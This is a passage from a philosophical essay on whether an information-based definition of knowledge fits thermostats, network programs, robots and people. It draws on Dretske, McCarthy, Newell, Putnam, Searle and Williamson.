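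On this account, thermometers, voltmeters and radios carry information but don't know anything, because knowledge is a *belief* that information causes. Suppose your friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes you believe that he has arrived, you know that he has. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, because the pattern that carried the information didn't cause your belief.

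Dretske does not require believers to be able to justify their beliefs, so frogs and dogs can know things. His theory also offers a way to avoid a problem for theories of knowledge as justified true belief. A person with good reasons for a false belief may correctly infer from it something that happens to be true, which looks like luck rather than knowledge. In his theory, no signal can carry false information, so the problem cannot arise in the same way. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) explains that this promised solution was the theory's main attraction for philosophers.

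A belief, unlike information, leaves out most of the detail. If you glance briefly at a room of 28 people, you may see all 28 without believing that there are 28, because you did not count. Likewise, a computer has to discard a letter A's size, colour and orientation to recognise it. Dretske calls this digitalization, and says that a machine that merely passed on everything it received would recognise nothing.

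A belief must also be able to be false. Dretske compares beliefs to blue ink on a map. The ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water where a careless mapmaker has put it on dry land. Neural structures acquire a similar role through learning. A child who has learned to recognise birds has a structure that developed to respond to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane triggers that structure, the child falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird.

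### Use, access and belief as extra conditions

If knowing requires being able to use information, having access to it, or forming a belief, then the objection is right that rocks know nothing and that the definition does not capture this sense of knowledge. The table applies each condition to three things, using one fact about each.

| Condition | Thermostat: the room is below 19 | Computer's case: where the object is | Rock: how its own atoms are arranged |
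|---|---|---|---|
| The information-based definition alone | Yes | Only if nothing else could have left the same marks | Yes, if the view includes the atoms |
| Its state guides what it does towards some goal | Yes | No | No |
| Someone can read its state without great effort | Yes | No | No |
| Its state is a belief in Dretske's sense | No | No | No |

The condition about use gives the answers most people would expect, but only because it mentions a goal. The states of rocks have effects too, since a warm rock melts the snow on top of it. In reply to Flint, the reader johnswentworth described information as a limit on action: a medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat both alike. The same limit underlies the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. It also applies to rocks, but a rock has no task at which it could do better by distinguishing more. The condition about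 use also excludes the map on the sunken ship.

If knowledge requires that the information be accessible, the map still counts as knowing something, since anyone on board could have read it. But access comes in degrees and depends on the reader, as it does with an encrypted message. Light marks photographic film much as it marks the computer's case, but people make film in order to read the marks. Flint similarly compared a chemistry textbook with the laboratory equipment from which one could, in principle, work out everything in it. One can answer more questions with the equipment, but answering the useful ones takes far less work with the textbook. Anyone who adds this condition must therefore specify who is reading and how much effort is allowed, much as an analyst using algorithmic knowledge must specify an algorithm.

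Dretske's condition is the most demanding. The thermostat discards detail, since it gives the same reading at 16, 17 and 18 degrees, and its designer gave that reading a role, as mapmakers do with blue ink. But the reading did not acquire its role through learning, so it is not a belief. The same is true of the program that sent packet 7. Anyone who adds this condition to keep rocks from knowing things must also deny that the sender knows its packet arrived, although the sender can delete its copy just as safely.

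## Whether this knowledge is a mental state

Dretske is not alone in requiring more for knowledge than the sender of packet 7 has. Other philosophers would object that the sender feels nothing, understands nothing, or has no mind for the knowledge to belong to. Their reasons fit into a single argument:

1. Knowing is a mental state.
2. A mental state requires more than information. It requires experience, belief, a meaning of its own, or a role in a mind.
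3. Information-based knowledge requires none of these.
4. So something can have information-based knowledge of a fact without knowing it.

Unlike the objection about rocks, this argument also applies to programs that use their information well, as the sender does when it deletes its copy.

### Is knowing always a mental state?

If knowledge is justified true belief, only part of it seems to be mental, because the truth of a belief usually depends on something outside the mind. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that knowing is nevertheless a mental state in its own right, not a combination of belief with other things. One of his examples is a burglar who spends all night searching a house, although the risk of discovery keeps growing. His persistence makes sense if he knew that there was a diamond in the house. A true belief would explain it less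 well, because he might have believed this only because someone had told him, wrongly, that the diamond was under the bed. He would then have given up after looking there.

Williamson's account and the information-based definition both make knowledge factive, and neither defines it in terms of belief. But Williamson is describing the state that explains the burglar's persistence, while Halpern and Moses want something much more general. Since they deny that there is one correct account of what it means for a processor to know a fact, they can accept that knowing is a mental state in burglars but not in packet senders.

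William Rapaport took a similar position in his review of Halpern's 1986 overview of the field. He put "knows" in quotation marks when he applied it to a processor, but he considered this use of possible worlds among the clearest and "least metaphysically suspect". He quotes a passage in which Halpern was unsure whether the model suited human reasoning.

Engineers may not be using "know" in a separate sense, though. Linguists test whether a word has separate senses by applying it once to two things. "The merchant and the river each had a bank" sounds like a pun, because "bank" has two unrelated meanings. "The clerk and the cash machine both refused Alice because neither knew whether she had the money" sounds ordinary. The test is not decisive, because people can mix literal and figurative speech without noticing. But it suggests that the two uses of "know" are related, and that an engineer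 who claims a separate sense should explain how it differs from the usual one.

Another option is to say that a program is informed of a fact, not that it knows it. Luciano Floridi, in *The Logic of Being Informed* (2006), treats being informed of a fact as a relation distinct from believing it and from knowing it. Being informed is factive, because Floridi does not count false information as information, but a machine can be informed without having a mind. His logic is weaker than S5 and, in particular, lacks the law that whoever is informed of something is also informed that they are informed of it.

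Information-based knowledge obeys all of Floridi's laws and this extra one, which the thermostat satisfies without any self-examination. We could therefore replace "knows" with "is informed" in every proof about cash machines and generals, and the proofs would remain valid. The argument about mental states would not be a problem for an engineer who did this. But we still wouldn't know whether the clerk and the cash machine are in similar states when neither can pay Alice.

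### When a machine's states work like ours

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought such similarities justified using the ordinary words. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he holds that we may ascribe beliefs or knowledge to a machine when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". He declines to answer objections that a machine has no mental qualities "unless it also does X". Existing machines have only a few such qualities, and different machines have different ones, so he considers each quality separately.

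McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature and on when it is a degree below. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He admits that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, and that he makes them partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy.

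When the upstairs of his house got too hot, this vocabulary helped him separate faults in the heating system's information from faults in what it could do. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the system could not turn off the flow of hot water.

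For the same reason, McCarthy would say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. From this description, the person repairing it can tell that the ​wires need checking, not the sensor. The thermostat also still knows this under the information-based definition, because cutting the wires does not change which temperatures fit its state.

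McCarthy argues that such talk can still be necessary when we have the complete program, because we often cannot observe its current state, and simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. He illustrates this with robots that live in Life, a simulated world in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a fixed rule. The robots could know their world's physics and initial state exactly, but any simulation they ran would fall behind the events themselves. To compete, they would still have to predict their rivals' actions from those rivals' beliefs and goals.

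The sender of packet 7 only partly passes McCarthy's test. When we say that a clerk knows a parcel arrived, we convey that she has information that rules out its loss, as the sender does for its packet. But we also convey that she could tell a customer, would be surprised to find the parcel still in the van, and could use the fact for an unplanned purpose. None of this is true of the sender. McCarthy's own criteria for ascribing beliefs also differ from the information-based definition. He wants the beliefs to include only fairly obvious consequences of one another, and he prefers the smallest set that accounts for the machine's behaviour, so a stone that never changes or does anything has no beliefs.

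Daniel Dennett had defended a similar view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it is rational and has certain beliefs and desires. In a later essay, "True Believers", he holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of cases, really is a believer. But it adds nothing to say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, since we already knew that it would not move.

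McCarthy agreed with Dennett's reasons but thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which McCarthy considered a cause of many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished between believing a law of logic and merely using it. The information-based definition does not allow this distinction, because under it every program knows the laws of logic.

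### Knowledge as a level of description

Allen Newell turned this practice into a theory in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). Engineers can describe the same computer in terms of voltages, bits, or the symbols a program handles. Newell proposed a further level, which describes the system as an agent with knowledge, goals and a set of possible actions. One law governs its behaviour: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this law predicts what the agent does.

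A programmer might say that a chess program cannot avoid a tie because it does not know about repeated positions. As Newell explains, this means that the program could not choose the right move with its present contents, however much processing it did.

Newell thought of knowledge as a potential for choosing actions, which a chess player's memory and methods of reasoning produce together, rather than as anything written in memory. He thought this because an observer who does not know how a player thinks cannot say in advance where the list of relevant facts ends. Someone looking at a chess position can ask whether the queen can take a pawn now, whether it can do so next move, whether it still could if the bishop moved, and so on.

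Like Halpern and Moses, he accepted that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. He called this an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone will find their way to their own bedroom, but bad for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

Knowledge in Newell's sense may also fail to determine the agent's choice. In a story by Frank Stockton, a princess has to signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he would have to marry. We can know everything the princess knows about the doors and still be unable to predict her signal, because she wants neither outcome.

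The table shows how these accounts differ.

| Account | Must the content be true? | Are goals necessary? | Are all logical consequences included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-based knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| McCarthy's beliefs | No | Not always | Only fairly obvious ones |
| Newell's knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |

The difference over truth matters when a thermostat's sensor is stuck on a cold reading. To predict that the thermostat will heat the house on a warm day, an observer using Newell's law has to ascribe to it the "knowledge" that it is cold, which most people would call a false belief. The difference over goals matters for the wall whose length varies with the temperature, because Newell ties knowledge to rationality and finds it unclear in what sense a system without rationality could know anything.

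Someone who believes that knowing requires a mind can reply that all these machines merely have reflexes. Undated course notes from Rutgers discuss this in connection with Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from desks. Herbert's parts did not send each other messages. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it, and the arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, it carried on as if it had found the can itself.

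By the information-based definition, the hand knows that something is between its fingers if nothing else can break the beam, but it does not know that the thing is a can. The notes suggest that what such machines lack may be learning, which lets a system check and correct its picture of the world beyond what its next action requires. This could plausibly distinguish a hand that closes on anything from an agent that knows what it is holding. But learning alone cannot make a state mental. A spam filter also learns, and people who doubt that the packet sender has a mind are unlikely to think that a spam filter has one.

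### Robots that behave as we do

The doubt is harder to sustain for a machine whose states are related to each other as ours are. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagines a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as humans. When Oscar sees something red, a switch inside him, flip-flop 72, is on. He can correctly report that something looks red without having heard of flip-flops, just as people reported what they saw before anyone understood the brain. Putnam puts quotation marks around the words for Oscar's mental states. Oscar's "knowing" has the same role in his behaviour as knowing has in ours, but it "may not be knowing", because he may not be conscious.

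Putnam adds that someone who knows a fact will answer a question about it correctly *if she wants to* and is not confused. Her wanting to answer correctly, in turn, affects her behaviour only if she knows the answer and wants nothing else more. Each psychological state affects behaviour only in combination with others, so we cannot define knowing by listing what a knower does. The sender of packet 7 has no wants and cannot be confused. If knowing is the kind of role Putnam describes, a state that only triggers a deletion plays a small part of it.

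Oscar plays the whole role, so his case raises the question of whether knowing also requires consciousness. Putnam considers arguments on both sides and finds that they all fail. He rejects, for example, the argument that Oscar cannot be conscious because somebody designed him. If we discovered that intelligent beings had designed us, we would not conclude that we had never been conscious.

Putnam responds to those who say that Oscar may or may not be conscious but that we can never find out. He supposes that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, and that Oscar wonders whether these are conscious. Oscar knows everything about how they are built and how they behave, and Putnam sees no reason to think that a further fact is hidden from Oscar. He concludes that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as fellow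 members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that they are conscious is neither true nor false. He would prefer to include them, because excluding a robot for being made of hard parts seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

Putnam's conclusion is controversial, since many people think that whether Oscar feels pain does not depend on what we decide. But knowing, unlike pain, does not require present experience. A woman in dreamless sleep still knows her mother's name. If knowing requires experience at all, it must be enough that the knower can have experiences at other times.

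People also seem to treat knowing and feeling differently when they speak. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. People found it much more natural to say that the corporation knew, believed or wanted something than that it was experiencing joy or feeling pain. This is some evidence that the ordinary word "know" does not imply feeling. But a corporation consists of people who do have feelings, and someone who says that it knows a fact may just mean that its managers know it, so we can learn little about thermostats from this result.

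### Whether the meaning is only in our eyes

John Searle objects that a machine could have exactly the right role and still understand nothing. In his best-known example, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with a large quantity of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can follow the rules to match the symbols he receives, purely by their shapes, with symbols to hand out in response. He does not know that the symbols he receives are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he hands out are correct answers. To people outside, he seems to be a native speaker, but he does not understand any of the Chinese, even though he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program.

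A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

When people say "The door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", Searle thinks they are speaking metaphorically. He argues that because our tools serve our purposes, we find it natural to describe them in words that apply literally only to us. In his view, cars, adding machines and programmed computers literally understand "exactly nothing".

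In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) compares the man who has memorised the rules to Mr Hyde, and the process he carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, if he meets certain other conditions. McCarthy also denies that he ascribes beliefs to all machinery. He ascribes none to light switches and telephones, because doing so does not help anyone to describe them. But he thinks it is useful to tell a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot. He compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would invent a number system just to count sets with no members or one member, but a system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

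McCarthy and Searle agree more than their tone suggests. McCarthy writes that a thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", and that the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's. The thermostat's state has no meaning that could support Searle's kind of understanding. But the information it carries does not come from us in the way the sentence's structure does. If the thermostat reads "cold" only at 18 degrees or below, that reading rules out 19 degrees even if nobody looks at it.

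Searle later argued that a physical system does not even have symbols of its own. Endicott (2020) reports in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* that Searle held such symbols do not exist "except in the eyes of the beholder". Whether a certain voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 would then depend on who is describing the computer. Newell had used almost the same phrase to deny this, arguing that levels of description such as the symbol level are not just in the eye of the beholder. Most electrical circuits do not have a symbol level, he argued, and nobody can make an arbitrary circuit into a computer by choosing to see it as one.

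The information-based definition does not depend on who is right about this. An analyst has to choose the thermostat's view, for example by including a certain voltage and ignoring the colour of the case. But it matters only which scenarios have the same voltage, not whether the analyst calls that voltage 0, 1 or "cold", and which scenarios have the same voltage depends on the wiring and the room. Searle's arguments therefore do not show that information-based knowledge exists only in our interpretation. If they succeed, they show that it is not understanding, which is what the argument about mental states requires.

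Dennett offers a way to close part of the gap. He points out that we could disconnect a simple thermostat from the heating and use it to control something else, so nothing about the device itself ties it to rooms. But suppose we gave it several ways to sense the room, let it recognise when the people there were shivering, and taught it where the fuel comes from. The more we added, the fewer other jobs it would suit, and the more reason we would have to say that its states were about that room. On this view, whether its states have a meaning of their own is a matter of degree. Searle would reply that no number of such additions produces understanding, since he could follow the rules for all of them without learning what they were about.

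### Applying the definition to people

The definition does not require experience, belief or understanding. We can test whether this makes a difference by applying the definition to people, who have all three and can tell us what they know.

A woman adopted at birth may have no idea who her biological parents are. Yet her DNA rules out everyone else, unless one of them has an identical twin. If her cells are part of her local state, then by the definition she knows who her parents are. The natural remedy is to choose a narrower view that contains only her memory and what she perceives. Designers can do this for a program by listing its variables, but a person has no such list, and we already have to know something about her mind to say which of her states make information available to *her*.

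Even a person's senses can carry information that the person does not know. In an example of Williamson's, Mr Magoo, a short-sighted cartoon character, looks at a distant tree that is 664 inches tall. He can see roughly how tall it is, but he cannot tell 664 inches from 665. An extra inch would still change the light that reaches his eyes, and probably the state of his eyes as well. If so, the state of his eyes carries information about the tree's height that he does not know.

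Williamson uses the example to argue against the law that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Magoo knows that, because his eyesight is limited, he could not rule out a given height if the tree were only one inch taller. Williamson then supposes that whenever Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it, and that he draws every conclusion he can.

- He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and he knows that he knows this.
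- If it were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it was not 0 inches. So he concludes that it is not 1 inch tall.
- By the same reasoning he concludes that it is not 2 inches tall, and so on up to 664.

But the tree is 664 inches tall, so the reasoning has led to a false conclusion. Williamson answers that people do not always know what they know. Our thermostat avoids the problem because, although it cannot distinguish 17 degrees from 18, it can distinguish 18 from 19, so the chain of reasoning stops there. Having the same local state is a transitive relation, unlike looking the same height, and human knowledge often depends on how things look.

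The definition does not always attribute too much knowledge to people. Newell discusses a puzzle of McCarthy's in which Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mary happens to have the same one. When Pat dials Mike's number, he also dials Mary's, but it does not follow that he knows Mary's number. The information-based definition gives the same result, because Pat does not know that the digits are Mary's if what he remembers is compatible with scenarios in which she has a different number.

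Searle's example is more troublesome. Suppose the building is on fire and one of the Chinese texts he has memorised correctly gives the left-hand door as the only way out. If the analyst considers only scenarios in which Chinese has its actual meaning and the text is true, Searle's memory rules out every other exit, so by the definition he knows which door to take. He would even give the right answer if asked in Chinese, but he would not know which way to run.

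Searle uses the information whenever he answers a question in Chinese, so the explanation cannot just be that it is inaccessible to him, as the contents of an encrypted message are to Eve. Robert Stalnaker's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) suggests a better explanation by arguing that information can be available to someone for one purpose and not for another. A good chess player may use a fact about the position in choosing her moves but be unable to state it. Searle has the opposite problem in the burning building, because he can state the fact in a language he does not understand but cannot act on it.

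Stalnaker, too, describes what people believe as a set of possibilities. In *Inquiry* (1984), he connects a belief with the world in two directions. Under good conditions, someone has the belief only if it is true, and the belief also disposes them to act in ways that would satisfy their wants if it were true. The information-based definition contains only a strict form of the first connection. Stalnaker also allows one person to have several separate states of belief, each guiding them in different situations, so they may believe two things without ever combining them.

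In a related notion from Halpern and Moses, a group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge. If one police officer knows that the robber drove a certain car, and another knows who was driving it that night, they have distributed knowledge of who the robber is. But if they never talk, neither of them knows. Machines in a computer network may likewise have distributed knowledge that they are all waiting for each other, and the designer has to add a procedure that lets one of them find out. If Stalnaker is right, a single person can also have separate pieces of knowledge that together imply a fact, yet not know that fact because they haven't put the pieces together.

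These examples support the argument, because in each of them a person's state or a group's combined state carries a fact that the person or people concerned do not know. The adopted woman, Mr Magoo and Searle are all conscious and have many beliefs that mean something to them, so having a mind is not enough for knowledge. The examples suggest that the information must also be able to guide what the person says, does and concludes, in combination with the person's other beliefs and wants. The sender of packet 7 uses its information for one purpose and has no other beliefs or wants for that information to combine with, so on this account of knowing, it does not know that its packet arrived.

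But none of the examples shows a person who knows a fact that their state does not carry. Such cases would exist if every conceivable scenario counted as possible, since someone who knows that it is raining could have the same memories after a perfect hallucination. People ignore such scenarios when they say what others know, much as a designer leaves out the least likely faults when modelling a system. If the analyst ignores the same scenarios, information-based knowledge is necessary for ordinary knowledge, though not sufficient.

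The proofs about ignorance, such as the one about the generals and their messengers, therefore apply to minds as well as programs. The proofs about knowledge do not carry over in the same way. If a program in a general's place received a reply to its message, we could prove from the protocol that it knew the message had arrived. To show that a human general knew this, we would also have to show that he had read and understood the reply.
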